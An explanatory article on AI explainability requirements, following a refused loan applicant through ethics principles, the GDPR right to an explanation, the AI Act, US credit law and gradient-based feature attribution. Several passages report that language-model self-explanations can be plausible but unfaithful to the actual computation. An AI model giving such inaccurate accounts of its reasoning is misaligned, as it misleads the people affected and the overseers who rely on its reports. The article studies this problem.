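# Explainability requirements for AI, from feature attribution to language models that explain themselves

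## What explainability requirements ask for

An explainability requirement is a rule or principle that those who use an AI system must be able to give reasons for its output that the person affected can understand. Researchers, expert groups and governments included such requirements in their statements on AI ethics between 2017 and 2019, and European data-protection law contains a related right. In the standard example, a woman applies for a bank loan, software scores her application, the bank refuses it, and she asks why.

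*AI Is Changing How Banks Decide Who Gets a Business Loan* (2026), from the trade outlet PYMNTS, described banks that let AI tools score borrowers and draft loan memos, often without updating their own rules. A month later, the advocacy group Better Markets criticised the AI guidance for banks from the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), a US federal regulator. The group said the guidance ignores the risk to fair lending when algorithms deny credit without clear reasons, according to *Watchdog says OCC's AI guidance for banks fails to protect loan applicants* (NJTODAY.NEWS, 2026).

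### Why the software does not show its reasons

The program that scored the application is probably a classifier, a model that assigns an input to one of a fixed set of outcomes, here grant or refuse. Developers start with records of past loans, each listing the borrower's details and whether the borrower repaid. A training procedure then adjusts the model's internal numbers until its outputs fit those records well. Logistic regression, an older type of classifier, produces a model that people can read. It multiplies each detail by a weight, adds up the products and converts the sum into a probability that the borrower will repay. Anyone who wants to know why an applicant was refused can look for the products that lowered the sum.

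Lenders have a reason not to stay with that. According to *Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives* (2026), a paper on explanations of credit risk, gradient-boosted trees now dominate the benchmarks for credit scoring, by a margin that institutions are unwilling to give up. Such a model consists of many small decision trees, often hundreds. Each tree puts an applicant through a few yes-or-no tests and adds a small amount to the score, and each new tree is trained to correct the errors of the earlier ones. The applicant's income may appear in a hundred trees, counting for her in some and against her in others, depending on her debts or her age, so the bank can inspect every test and still be unable to give her an explanation.

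A language model works differently. It takes a passage of text, computes how probable each possible next word or piece of a word is, picks one, and repeats. Its internal numbers run into the billions, and no person can read a reason off them either. But the bank can now ask the model to explain a refusal and get a fluent paragraph back. That paragraph is a self-explanation, meaning text in which a language model gives reasons for its own output. The model produces it word by word, like everything else it writes, and nothing in that process guarantees that the stated reasons match the computation that led to the refusal. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026), a position paper on self-explanations, calls it unlikely that they reflect genuine introspection. It adds that a prompt asking for an explanation can influence the decision itself.

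### The principle in its texts

The earliest of the well-known texts is the Future of Life Institute's *Asilomar AI Principles* (2017), a list of 23 principles from a conference that January. Three of them bear on explanation. Under "failure transparency", it should be possible to find out why an AI system caused harm. Under "judicial transparency", an autonomous system that takes part in a judicial decision should provide a satisfactory explanation that a competent human authority can audit. Under "responsibility", designers and builders are "stakeholders in the moral implications" of what their systems do.

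The loan applicant gets little from this. Her case is not before a court. If a refusal counts as a harm, it should be possible to discover the cause, but no principle on the list specifies who should be able to do so or entitles her to an explanation. Even in judicial cases, the explanation goes to an auditor, and the principle does not mention the person whom the decision concerns. The computer scientist Bill Hibbard objected within weeks in *The Asilomar AI Principles Should Include Transparency About the Purpose and Means* (2017). He called the two transparency principles helpful but much too narrow, because many actions of advanced systems will be too complex and subtle for people to perceive. On that view, an explanation required only after a visible harm or a court case comes too late.

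The word "explicability" got its place in the debate from Floridi, Cowls and colleagues (2018), in *AI4People*, the report of a committee of 12 experts with the philosopher Luciano Floridi in the chair. The committee saw that organisations were already producing lists of AI principles in quantity, so it set out to condense them. It took six documents:

- the Asilomar list
- the Montreal Declaration for Responsible AI
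- the general principles of the engineers' association IEEE
- a statement by the European Commission's ethics advisers
- a report by a committee of the UK House of Lords
- the tenets of the Partnership on AI, an association of companies, researchers and civil-society groups

Together these contained 47 principles. Most of them fit under the four principles that medical ethics already uses: beneficence (do good), non-maleficence (do no harm), autonomy and justice.

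In all six documents, Floridi and colleagues also found a demand that the first four principles did not cover, which was to understand AI decision-making and hold it to account. The documents used different names for it, including "transparency", "intelligibility" and "accountability". Floridi and colleagues made it a fifth principle, explicability, which combines intelligibility (an answer to "how does it work?") with accountability (an answer to "who is responsible for the way it works?"). Floridi and Cowls kept both parts when they restated the scheme in *A Unified Framework of Five Principles for AI in Society* (2019).

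Floridi and colleagues argue for a fifth principle because the other four cannot be applied without it. Nobody can tell whether a system does good or harm without some understanding of what it does. People can't really choose to hand a decision over to a machine unless they know how it would act in their place. Justice requires that someone answer for a bad outcome, and that takes some idea of why it happened. Medicine could leave this principle unstated, perhaps because a patient can usually ask the doctor. With AI, a small fraction of humanity designs systems that affect nearly everyone else, so they want terms that the "person 'on the street'" can readily understand.

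They had cases like the loan in mind, naming creditworthiness and parole as fields in which a "black box" mentality, the belief that such systems are beyond human understanding and therefore beyond control, can lead people to abandon their responsibility. The fourth of their 20 recommendations calls for a framework under which individuals can obtain a "factual, direct, and clear explanation" of a decision-making process, especially when the consequences are unwelcome. This demands far more than anything in the Asilomar list, because the explanation goes to the individual, has to be factual as well as clear, and covers any socially significant decision. But the recommendation is addressed to policymakers, who are to develop the framework industry by industry, so a bank reading it in 2018 could correctly conclude that it did not have to do anything yet.

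The European Commission's High-Level Expert Group on AI used the same word in its ethics guidelines of 2019. It asked developers and users of AI to keep their processes transparent, to communicate openly what a system can do and what it is for, and to make decisions explainable, "to the extent possible", to the people affected directly or indirectly. The group argued that without such information, a person cannot properly contest a decision. It acknowledged that nobody can always say why a model produced a particular output, or which combination of inputs contributed to it. For these black-box cases, it suggested other measures, such as traceability and auditability. An auditor may then be able to follow a complete record of how the bank built and ran its model, but the applicant would still not know why she was refused.

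The OECD's *Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence* (2019) was the first intergovernmental standard on AI and now has 47 adherents, according to the OECD. It is not legally binding, but it specifies who should act. It defines "AI actors" as all those who play an active part in the life cycle of a system, including organisations that deploy or operate one. A bank that uses a model it bought from another company is therefore an AI actor.

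Principle 1.3 of the Recommendation, "Transparency and explainability", names two properties. Explainability, the narrower one, means that someone can give a person reasons for a system's output in a form that the person understands. Transparency is openness about a system, which can mean giving reasons for one decision, documenting a model, or merely disclosing that AI is in use. Principle 1.3 covers all of these, but later rules for language models do not always require the same ones.

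In May 2024, the OECD revised the part of its principle that covers reasons for individual decisions. Under the 2019 version, people adversely affected by an AI system were supposed to be able to challenge the outcome "based on plain and easy-to-understand information on the factors, and the logic" behind it. The revised version puts the plain information on factors and logic in a separate clause about understanding the output, which begins "where feasible and useful". The clause on challenges now calls only for information that enables a challenge, without specifying what kind.

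The OECD describes this change as a clarification of what AI actors should disclose, but it also extends the disclosure. The new clause adds the sources of the data and, to account for generative AI, covers "content" as well as predictions, recommendations and decisions. The 2019 version was already conditional, since the whole principle applied only as "appropriate to the context" and "consistent with the state of art". Still, the applicant could point to one sentence in it that tied her challenge to the bank's reasons, whereas the new wording lets the bank reply that giving reasons was not feasible.

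The accountability half has lasted better, since both versions make AI actors accountable for the proper functioning of their systems. The revision (OECD, 2024) moved the duty of traceability from the safety principle to the accountability principle. Traceability means keeping track of data sets, processes and decisions so that someone can analyse an output later.

### Convincing explanations and true ones

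All of these texts ask for explanations that people can understand, but only the AI4People recommendation also asks for explanations to be "factual". Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) make this distinction precise in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*. They define plausibility as how convincing an explanation is to humans and faithfulness as how accurately it reflects the model's true reasoning process, and an explanation can have either one without the other.

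Suppose the bank writes to tell the applicant that it refused her because her credit history is too short. She has borrowed for only three years, so she believes it. In fact, the model gave her credit history almost no weight, and her postcode was the deciding factor. The explanation is plausible but false, and it may lead her to wait two years, apply again from the same address and be refused again.

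Suppose the bank instead sends her the whole model, with every number and operation in it. Gilpin and colleagues point out in *Explaining Explanations* (2018) that a self-contained program can always be explained this way, and that the explanation is perfectly complete. It is as faithful as an explanation can be, but she cannot understand it. The paper describes a general trade-off in which the most accurate explanations are hard for people to interpret and the easiest ones often have little predictive power.

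The false letter is the worse of the two failures, because with the unreadable printout the applicant at least knows she has not had an answer. Jacovi and Goldberg give the example of a judge who sees a model's forecast that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation that the judge takes for the model's actual reasoning. They write that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case there. Language models make this kind of failure easy to produce. Some lenders' tools compute a score for each of the applicant's details and then have a language model turn the scores into prose, and *Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives* warns that a rationale with no basis in the scores is more persuasive than the correct one. A bank that wants the correspondence to end has an incentive to make its explanation plausible. In a follow-up, *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their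 Social Attribution* (2020), Jacovi and Goldberg argue that plausibility is best seen as an incentive of whoever does the explaining, and that pursuing it in AI explanations is an ethical issue.

The applicant cannot protect herself by reading carefully. People cannot judge faithfulness by looking at an explanation, as Jacovi and Goldberg note, because anyone who understood the model well enough to judge would not have needed the explanation. Researchers have to test for it indirectly, and the two found three assumptions beneath the tests in use:

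- Two models make the same predictions if and only if they reason in the same way. A method that explains two such models differently is therefore unfaithful.
- A model decides similar cases similarly if and only if its reasoning is similar. Two nearly identical applicants whom the bank refused should get nearly identical explanations.
- Some parts of the input count for more than others, and they contribute independently. If a tester deletes the parts that an explanation marks as important, the decision should change.

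Jacovi and Goldberg do not endorse all of these assumptions, least of all the last. *From Plausible to Actionable* points out that the assumption about two models also fits language models poorly, because the same model can give different answers to the same input on different runs.

Such tests are much better at catching an unfaithful explanation than at certifying a faithful one. Any explanation short enough to read leaves something out, so a determined tester will find a case where it goes wrong. Jacovi and Goldberg therefore call strict faithfulness a "unicorn" and propose judging faithfulness by degree, asking whether an explanation is faithful enough to be useful for a given model and kind of case. Six years later, the field still has no settled way to judge this. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, a doctoral thesis from Copenhagen, Sun (2026)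 treats the reliability of existing faithfulness measures as something to be tested. Sun also adds utility to the other two qualities, meaning whether an explanation helps people achieve what they wanted it for.

An explanation can be useful without being true. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that explains its output by highlighting words in a text. It highlights random content words when the output is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users soon trust the sensible-looking highlights, catch more of the errors and do better at their task, even though every explanation they saw was false.

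### Four questions for any explanation

An answer to "How does it work?" can fail because the person asking cannot understand it, as with the unreadable printout, or because it is false, as with the letter about her credit history. Testing for intelligibility, one of the two halves of explicability, therefore means asking both whether the person can understand the answer and whether it is true.

Accountability also needs two things. The applicant must be able to act on the reason she gets, and someone must be there to respond when she does. Floridi and colleagues want a process of redress, with a guided way to lodge complaints, perhaps an "AI ombudsperson", and a clear allocation of accountability to people or organisations. They expect all of this to rely on the explanations in their fourth recommendation. The applicant can use the reason to contest the decision, as the European expert group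 and the OECD had in mind. She can also use it to improve her next application, for example by paying off a credit card first. That doesn't strictly hold anybody to account, but many refused applicants want a reason for this purpose.

This gives four questions to put to any explanation, whether it is a list of scores or a paragraph from a language model:

1. Can the person understand it?
2. Is it true of the process that produced the output?
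3. Can the person act on it, or contest the decision with it?
4. Does someone answer for it?

A good answer to one question does not make up for a bad answer to another. The false letter is easy to understand, and a named manager may have signed it. If the manager knows no more about the refusal than the letter contains, the signature adds little. Truth has to be a matter of degree, for the reasons Jacovi and Goldberg give. The standard should presumably be higher when the person has more to lose. Critics doubt that explanations achieve enough to be worth requiring, and that dispute is also about how often the answers are yes.

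Most texts that state the principle were written when the system was usually a classifier that output a decision. A bank with a language model can now produce a well-written explanation for every refusal on demand, and so appear to meet the requirement better than any bank could in 2018. The principle still applies in substance only if the answer to all four questions can still be yes.

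## The legal right to an explanation

Unlike the ethics principles, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's data-protection law, is legally binding on banks. It has applied since 25 May 2018, and it restricts automated decisions about people and entitles them to information about such decisions. From 2016, lawyers disagreed about whether these rules give people a right to an explanation, meaning a legal right to learn how an automated decision about them was made. In February 2025, the EU's highest court ruled that they do.

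### What the GDPR provides

The GDPR places its duties on the "controller", the organisation that decides why and how to process personal data. In the loan case this is the bank, and also any credit agency that computes a score for the bank. Four parts of the regulation matter here:

- Article 22 gives people a right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way. There are three exceptions: the decision is necessary for a contract with the person, a law authorises it, or the person has explicitly consented. A controller that relies on contract or consent must let the person obtain human intervention, state her point of view and contest the decision.
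- Articles 13 and 14 oblige the controller to inform people around the time it collects their data. If it makes decisions of the Article 22 kind, it must disclose this and give "meaningful information about the logic involved", along with the significance and expected consequences of the processing.
- Article 15 entitles people to the same information on request, in the same words, together with a copy of their data.
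- Recital 71 belongs to the preamble, whose numbered statements help courts to interpret the articles but do not bind anyone by themselves. It lists the safeguards that should accompany automated decisions, and one of them is the right "to obtain an explanation of the decision reached".

Recital 71 also gives the automatic refusal of an online credit application as an example of a decision with significant effects, so the drafters had loan applicants in mind. Yet the binding list of safeguards in Article 22 does not contain the word "explanation".

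All of this depends on the decision being "solely" automated. *Explaining automated decision-making* (Rijo, 2026) traces the idea to a 1978 French law that barred courts from basing an assessment of human behaviour on automated processing alone. A controller could try to avoid such a rule by having an employee approve every output, but 2017 guidelines from the EU's data-protection authorities require the human involvement to be meaningful and "not a token review". If a loan officer weighs the case and uses the model's score as one consideration among several, Article 22 does not apply, and the duty to give information about the logic may not apply either.

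### The dispute over the text

Bryce Goodman and Seth Flaxman opened the debate in 2016 with *European Union Regulations on Algorithmic Decision-Making and a "Right to Explanation"*. They predicted that the GDPR would in effect let people ask for an explanation of an algorithm's decision about them. They based this on the duty to give meaningful information about the logic involved, which a company can hardly fulfil if nobody can interpret its model. At a minimum, they wanted an account of how the inputs relate to the predictions, such as which features count most or whether the model is less likely to recommend loans to minority applicants. Both examples describe the model as a whole, so an applicant could know them and still not know why the bank refused her.

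In *Why a Right to Explanation of Automated Decision-Making Does Not Exist* (2017), Sandra Wachter, Brent Mittelstadt and Luciano Floridi distinguished explanations of how a system works in general from explanations of a specific decision. A controller can give the general kind before making a decision, but it can explain a specific decision only afterwards. The three then examined the parts of the GDPR that might contain a right to an explanation of a specific decision.

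Article 22 was the obvious place to look for a right to an explanation, but its list of safeguards does not include one. The European Parliament had proposed putting it in the article itself, and the final negotiations left it in the recital, so Wachter and her co-authors took the omission to be deliberate. Articles 13 and 14 could not supply the right because the controller has to inform people when it collects their data, before there is any decision to explain. Article 15 was harder to rule out, since a person can use it after a refusal. Wachter and her co-authors argued that it repeats the wording of Articles 13 and 14, including the forward-looking phrase "envisaged consequences", and should therefore cover the same general information. In their view, people had only a limited "right to be informed".

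They did not welcome this result and recommended that legislators create the missing right. Floridi's reading of the GDPR may explain why the AI4People committee asked policymakers for such a right a year later.

Andrew Selbst and Julia Powles replied in *Meaningful Information and the Right to Explanation* (2017) that "meaningful" information has to mean something to the person who receives it, who probably has no technical training, and has to help her use her rights. Article 22 gives her a right to contest the decision, and a general description of credit scoring is of little use for that. They also disputed the distinction between explaining the system and explaining the decision. Many of these models always give the same output for the same input, so anyone who fully understands the system and knows the input can work out the decision.

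The full model determines the refusal, but receiving it would not help the applicant understand the decision, which weakens the second of these arguments. The argument from purpose does not have this problem. If Article 22 lets people contest a decision, it is odd to read Article 15 so narrowly that they must do so without knowing the reasons. Wachter and her co-authors could still cite the drafting history against this argument, and neither side had a judgment from the Court of Justice.

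In *Slave to the Algorithm?* (2017), Lilian Edwards and Michael Veale thought that both sides expected too much from the right. They found its legal basis uncertain and its conditions restrictive. Many systems that people worry about advise a human and so do not decide "solely" by automated means, and Recital 63 protects trade secrets. They also doubted that "the logic involved" fits the explanations computer scientists can produce, some of which describe only the model's behaviour around one person's case.

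Edwards and Veale's larger objection, which would hold even if the law were clear, is that an individual right works only for people with the time and knowledge to use it. They warned of a "transparency fallacy", in which a remedy on paper hides how little it does. A refused applicant may learn that her postcode counted against her, but her own file will not show that the model treats everyone in that postcode worse. Edwards and Veale preferred duties that apply to the controller whether or not anybody complains, such as the impact assessments that the GDPR requires for risky processing.

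### When a score counts as a decision

The Court of Justice of the EU first had to settle who must provide the information. In *SCHUFA*, case C-634/21, a bank had refused a woman a loan after receiving a negative score from SCHUFA, Germany's main credit agency. She asked SCHUFA how it had calculated the score. SCHUFA told her the score and outlined its method, but kept the factors and their weights secret. It argued that it only supplied the score and that the bank made the decision.

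On that view, she would have got no explanation from anyone, because the bank had made the decision without knowing how the score was calculated, and the agency, which did know, had made no "decision". On 7 December 2023, the Court closed this gap by reading "decision" broadly. It held that a credit score is itself an automated decision if the company receiving it "draws strongly" on it when entering into, refusing or ending a contract. According to the German court that had referred the case, a low score led to a refusal almost every time. Rijo writes that the ruling brought credit bureaus under Article 22 alongside lenders.

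The judgment also makes nominal human involvement less useful. If a bank employee signs every refusal but nearly always follows the score, the score itself counts as the decision.

### The ten-euro phone contract

The Court of Justice of the EU settled the dispute in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), case C-203/22. The case began when a mobile phone operator in Austria refused a woman, called CK in the judgment, a contract that would have cost her 10 euros a month. An automated assessment by the company that is now Dun & Bradstreet Austria had found her not creditworthy enough.

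CK complained to the Austrian data protection authority, which ordered the company to explain the logic of the assessment. The company challenged the order in court, claiming trade secrecy. It had told CK that it gave certain socio-demographic data about her "equal weighting", but the Federal Administrative Court found in October 2019 that this did not enable her to understand how her score was produced. After that decision became final, CK asked the City of Vienna to enforce it. The city refused, saying the company had already done enough, although the company had supplied nothing further since the ruling.

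CK sued again, this time before the Administrative Court in Vienna, which asked an expert what the company would have to disclose. The expert said it would have to disclose at least the personal data behind each factor, the mathematical formula, the value CK had received on each factor, and the intervals within which different data receive the same value. To let her check the answer, the expert also wanted a list of scores the company had computed with the same rule in the six months before and after hers.

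There was good reason to check the information CK had received. It included a score and showed very good credit standing, but the assessment that reached the phone operator had her as unable to afford 10 euros a month. Unlike the bank's letter about a short credit history in the earlier example, which was false but consistent with the refusal, CK's explanation pointed towards acceptance. The Vienna court pointed out that the right of access is useless if a controller can supply incorrect information without consequences, and it referred the question to the Court of Justice.

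### What the Court requires

The Court began with the phrase "meaningful information about the logic involved", whose wording differs between the official languages. For "meaningful", the Dutch version uses a word meaning "useful" and the Romanian one meaning "relevant", while the German word can refer to both the intelligibility and the value of the information. The Court treated these meanings as complementary. For "logic", it found Czech and Polish terms that translate as "procedure" and "principles", and it used both terms in the rest of the judgment.

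The Court then considered the purpose of the information, much as Selbst and Powles had done. It held that the main purpose is to let people express their view on an automated decision and contest it, which they cannot fully do without understanding the reasons. Recital 71 does provide for an explanation, and although it is not binding in itself, the Court used it to interpret Article 15, which is binding. The Court concluded in paragraph 57 that Article 15 gives the person a "genuine right to an explanation". The explanation must cover both how the mechanism works and the result of the decision, so the right includes both kinds of explanation that Wachter and her co-authors had distinguished. Their argument about the list in Article 22 may still be correct, but it no longer matters much.

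The explanation must describe the procedure and principles "actually applied" to the person's data to reach the result, in a form that is concise, intelligible and easily accessible (paragraph 58). Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step is concise and intelligible enough to meet this requirement (paragraph 59). The person must be able to understand which of her data the system used, and the controller must provide the explanation even when the operations are complex (paragraph 61).

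These paragraphs demand both qualities that Jacovi and Goldberg distinguished. "Actually applied" requires faithfulness, which rules out the bank's false letter, however well the applicant understands it. The rejection of formulas and step-by-step descriptions rules out the complete but unreadable printout. Under paragraph 61, a lender cannot use the trade-off between accuracy and readability as a defence by arguing that its model is accurate because it is complicated, and too complicated to explain. It has to find an explanation anyway or use a model that it can explain.

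The Court suggested one way of doing so in paragraph 62, where it said the Vienna court could find it transparent and intelligible enough to tell CK to what extent different personal data would have changed the result. Computer scientists call this a counterfactual explanation. Lenders have an interest in it because it can be short and need not reveal the formula. But the Court left the finding to the Vienna court and addressed only transparency and intelligibility. Such an explanation would presumably still have to be true of the model the company used.

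In paragraphs 64 and 65, the Court dealt with the contradiction in CK's file. If the company had simply failed to give her the profile it sent to the phone operator, she could obtain that profile under her right of access. But an explanation of why the two results differed falls within the information about the logic, so the company had to explain how the "actual" profiling had reached its result. This is the judgment's clearest application of the faithfulness requirement, because the company had described to CK a calculation with equal weights, rather than the one that had counted against her.

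The Court did not define how to test an explanation for faithfulness. It neither adopted nor rejected the expert's list as a whole, and it did not give CK a general right to the comparison scores. Her right to check that her personal data are correct comes from another part of Article 15 (paragraph 63), but a company can hold correct data about someone and still misdescribe how its model used the data. A refused applicant will find such a misdescription hard to notice unless the company contradicts itself as openly as this one did.

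### Trade secrets

Under the Court's ruling on trade secrets, authorities and courts do the checking. Austrian law had generally denied people access to their data where this would endanger a business secret of the controller or of someone else. The Court held in paragraphs 74 to 76 that such a rule is incompatible with the GDPR, because EU law requires the interests to be balanced case by case and a member state cannot fix the result in advance.

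A controller that considers part of the explanation secret must now hand that part to the competent authority or court, which weighs the interests and decides how much the person gets to see. The same procedure applies where an explanation would reveal other people's personal data, as the expert's list of comparison scores might have done.

This arrangement partly solves the problem that readers cannot tell whether an explanation is faithful just by reading it. An authority with the formula and the data can rerun the calculation and compare the result with what the company told the applicant, though authorities may not have the staff to do this for ordinary refusals. CK's case suggests that this route can also be slow, since the Court ruled more than five years after she first won, in a dispute about 10 euros a month. Later claimants may fare better. Rijo reports that an Austrian court applied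 the judgment on 28 May 2025 and gave a credit agency four weeks to supply information that complied with it.

### The AI Act

Article 13 of the EU's AI Act of 2024 requires companies that develop high-risk AI systems, including those that assess individuals' creditworthiness, to design them so that the organisations using them, which the Act calls deployers, can interpret the output and use it appropriately. The instructions for use must include, where applicable, information that helps to explain the output. This may enable a bank to explain why it refused someone credit, but Article 13 doesn't give the applicant a right to that explanation.

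The EU AI Act provides a right to an explanation in Article 86, headed "Right to Explanation of Individual Decision-Making". The article applies when a deployer bases a decision on the output of a high-risk system listed in Annex III of the Act. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects, and the affected person must consider that it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. They can then obtain from the deployer "clear and meaningful explanations" of the AI system's role in the decision-making procedure and the main elements of the decision.

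Unlike Article 22 of the GDPR, Article 86 of the AI Act is not limited to decisions based solely on automated processing. If a loan officer considers a model's output before refusing a loan, Article 22 does not apply, but the bank may owe the applicant an explanation under Article 86. Article 86 does not apply where other EU law already provides the same right, so a fully automated refusal remains mainly a matter for the GDPR.

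Article 86 requires an explanation to contain less than the Court of Justice does. A bank could describe the system's role by writing that it produced a risk score, which the loan officer considered, and could list income and existing debts as the main elements of the decision. This might be clear, and even correct, without showing how the model turned the applicant's data into the score. Courts may come to read "meaningful" here as strictly as they read it in the GDPR, but Article 86 has no phrase like "actually applied" that obliges them to.

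It is also uncertain when the right begins. The Act became generally applicable on 2 August 2026. A few days before, the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), Regulation 2026/1744, entered into force and changed the dates in Article 113. Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III, which include Article 13, now apply from 2 December 2027 to the systems in Annex III, including credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products. Article 86 is in a different chapter that the amendment does not postpone, so on the plain wording of Article 113, the right to an explanation has existed since 2 August 2026.

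A bank could reply that Article 86 covers only high-risk systems. Article 6(2), which classifies the systems in Annex III as high-risk, is postponed until December 2027, so on this argument no credit model is legally high-risk before then and Article 86 has nothing to apply to. The applicant could answer that Article 86 refers to Annex III directly, and that legislators who postponed three sections by name could have postponed Article 86 too if they had wanted to.

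The bank could also cite Article 111, which the same regulation amended. For high-risk systems on the market before the postponed rules start, the Act applies to operators only if the design changes significantly after that date. Systems meant for public authorities have a separate deadline in 2030. Read literally, Article 111 would exempt a commercial bank's existing credit model from Article 86 unless its design changes significantly.

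The Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* lists both the general date and the postponed one but does not address Article 86. It reports that the European Commission published draft guidelines on classifying high-risk systems in May 2026, and that several member states had yet to appoint supervisory authorities. An applicant who invoked Article 86 today would be relying on the better reading of Article 113, though that reading is not settled. She also might not know she had a reason to invoke it, because deployers' duty under Article 26 to tell people that a high-risk system was involved in a decision about them now starts in December 2027.

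### The proposal to change Article 22

The GDPR may change. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed amending it as part of the Digital Omnibus, a package of revisions to several digital laws. The part on the AI Act is now law, but the part on data protection is still being negotiated.

The Commission proposed replacing Article 22's right not to be subject to automated decisions, which has exceptions, with a statement that such decisions are allowed if one of the conditions is met. Authorities and the Court of Justice had read the existing wording as a prohibition, which protects people even if they never invoke it. The proposal would also widen the contract exception. At present, a bank relying on it has to show that the automated decision is necessary for the contract, which is difficult if a loan officer could have made the same decision. Under the proposal, the exception would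 apply "regardless of whether the decision could be taken otherwise".

The member states, which negotiate in the Council of the EU, have resisted the first change more than the second. EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026), by a network of digital-rights groups, welcomed an early compromise text that appeared to drop the new structure of Article 22. A revised draft of 21 May, the Council of the EU's *Digital Omnibus* (2026), restores the phrase "right not to be subject to a decision". Agence Europe's *Cyprus Presidency of EU Council presents revised proposal on simplification of GDPR* also highlighted that the preamble restates that right. But the draft appears to keep the Commission's view of necessity, since its recital 38 states that a controller may automate a decision even if a human could also make it.

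A blocking minority led by Germany and Poland stopped that draft at the end of June, according to EDRi's *The Digital Omnibus is going on summer break. Your rights are not* (2026). Two European Parliament committees published a joint draft report the same month. It largely keeps the safeguards on automated decision-making from an earlier draft by the civil liberties committee, according to MLex's *Data intermediation, Data Act expanded in EU lawmakers' Digital Omnibus draft report* (2026).

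The member states agreed on a position on 21 October, as the Council of the EU announced in *Digital rulebook* (2026). White's *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* describes what that position would change for personal data, AI training and cookies but does not mention Article 22, so the May draft remains the best indication of what the Council wants there. Negotiations between the institutions can begin once Parliament has its own position. On 19 November, a coalition of organisations was still urging legislators not to sacrifice citizens' rights, in LDH's *Un an plus tard, une large coalition lance un appel aux législateurs* (2026). Article 22 therefore continues to apply unchanged.

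A less prominent amendment could have affected the right to an explanation more. People obtain the explanation through an access request under Article 15, and the Commission proposed letting controllers refuse such requests, or charge for them, if a person abuses the right "for purposes other than the protection of their data". People who are refused a loan usually want to contest the refusal or get the loan, and a bank could have called that another purpose, even though the Court of Justice regards contesting the decision as the main purpose of the information. The May draft instead requires the controller to demonstrate an abusive intention, and mentions people who provoke a refusal of their access request in order to claim compensation. That version poses little risk to ordinary loan applicants.

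The United Kingdom kept the GDPR when it left the EU, but it has already loosened its version of Article 22. Since 5 February 2026, as Rijo explains, UK law has generally permitted significant automated decisions, subject to safeguards, unless they involve specially protected data such as health or ethnicity.

### Reasons for refusal in US credit law

In the United States, the applicant's right to an explanation would come from credit law rather than a general law on automated decisions. Congress amended the Equal Credit Opportunity Act in 1976 to make lenders give reasons when they refuse credit. Regulation B, which implements the Act, calls the refusal an "adverse action". The lender normally has 30 days after receiving a completed application to notify the applicant, and the notice must either give the reasons or tell her that she can ask for them. These rules apply whether a person, a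 scorecard or a neural network made the decision.

The reasons must be the principal ones, and they must be specific. A lender cannot merely write that she fell short of its internal standards or failed to reach the required score. The official commentary on Regulation B adds that the reasons must be the actual ones, even if the applicant cannot see how they relate to creditworthiness, and gives "age of automobile" as an example. This requirement predates the European Court's "actually applied" by decades, but the American rule requires much less explanation. The lender does not have to explain how or why a factor counted against her, and the commentary says that more than four reasons are unlikely to help. "Length of residence" can be a sufficient reason, even if the lender does not say whether she has lived there for too short a time.

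The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the federal agency responsible for Regulation B, applied these rules to machine learning in two circulars. In Circular 2022-03, the CFPB took the position that a lender may not use a complex algorithm if this prevents it from giving specific and accurate reasons, and that not understanding its own model is no defence. It added that lenders using separate software to approximate the reasons of an opaque model must be able to validate the approximation, which may be impossible. Circular 2023-03 covers the sample form that many lenders copy, which includes a checklist of common reasons. If none of them is the real reason, the lender has to write its own, and a broad label such as "purchasing history" may not be specific enough when the decision was based on particular purchases.

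The current status of these circulars is uncertain. The Bureau can withdraw such guidance without changing a regulation, and in May 2025 it withdrew 67 guidance documents at once. A lender that ignored the circulars would still be bound by the Act and Regulation B, including the duty to state the principal reasons, but it would have more room to argue about what accuracy means for a complex model.

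Even a simple scorecard leaves some room for argument about the principal reasons, because the commentary accepts different methods of selecting them. One method is to find the factors on which the applicant fell furthest below the average of those who only just passed. Another is to compare her with the average of all applicants. Suppose she gets 20 points for the length of her credit history and 10 for her level of debt. Applicants who only just passed averaged 35 and 15, so she is 15 points short on credit history and 5 short on debt. All applicants together averaged 28 and 30, so she is 8 short on credit history and 20 short on debt. By the first method, the lender's main reason is her credit history, and she can do little about that except wait. By the second, it is her debt, which she might start paying off.

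## Feature attribution: scoring the inputs behind a decision

Gradient-boosted trees and neural networks don't assign points to each detail of an application as a scorecard does, so lenders that use them need separate software to estimate what each detail contributed. This is called feature attribution, and it gives every part of the input a score for its contribution to the output. A part can be an applicant's income, a pixel in a photograph or a word in a letter.

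A short list of scores is easy to read, but it is harder to tell whether the scores describe the model accurately, partly because each method defines "contributed" differently.

### Gradients

The simplest definition is sensitivity, meaning how much the output changes when one input changes slightly. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, applied it to networks that classify photographs. They began with a linear model, where the size of a pixel's fixed weight shows how much the pixel matters. A deep network has no fixed weights of this kind, but close to one particular image I₀ a linear function approximates it:

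S(I) ≈ wᵀI + b, where w = ∂S/∂I at I₀

Here S is the network's score for a class such as "dog", and w is the gradient, which lists how fast S changes as each pixel changes. Software can compute w in a single backward pass through the network. Colouring each pixel by the size of its entry in w produces a saliency map, on which bright spots mark the pixels that affect the score most.

In a loan model, the gradient gives the change in predicted risk for one more euro of income or debt. The gradient fails as a score where the model is flat. Suppose the model treats all debts above 20,000 euros as equally bad, and an applicant owes 30,000. One euro less would not change her predicted risk, so her debt gets a score of zero, even if it is the only reason she was refused.

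Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, illustrate the problem with the function f(x) = 1 − max(0, 1 − x). It rises from 0 at x = 0 to 1 at x = 1 and then stays flat. At x = 2 the gradient is zero, although x has lifted the output from 0 to 1. Their solution, integrated gradients, adds up the gradients along a straight line from a baseline x′ to the actual input x:

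IGᵢ(x) = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα

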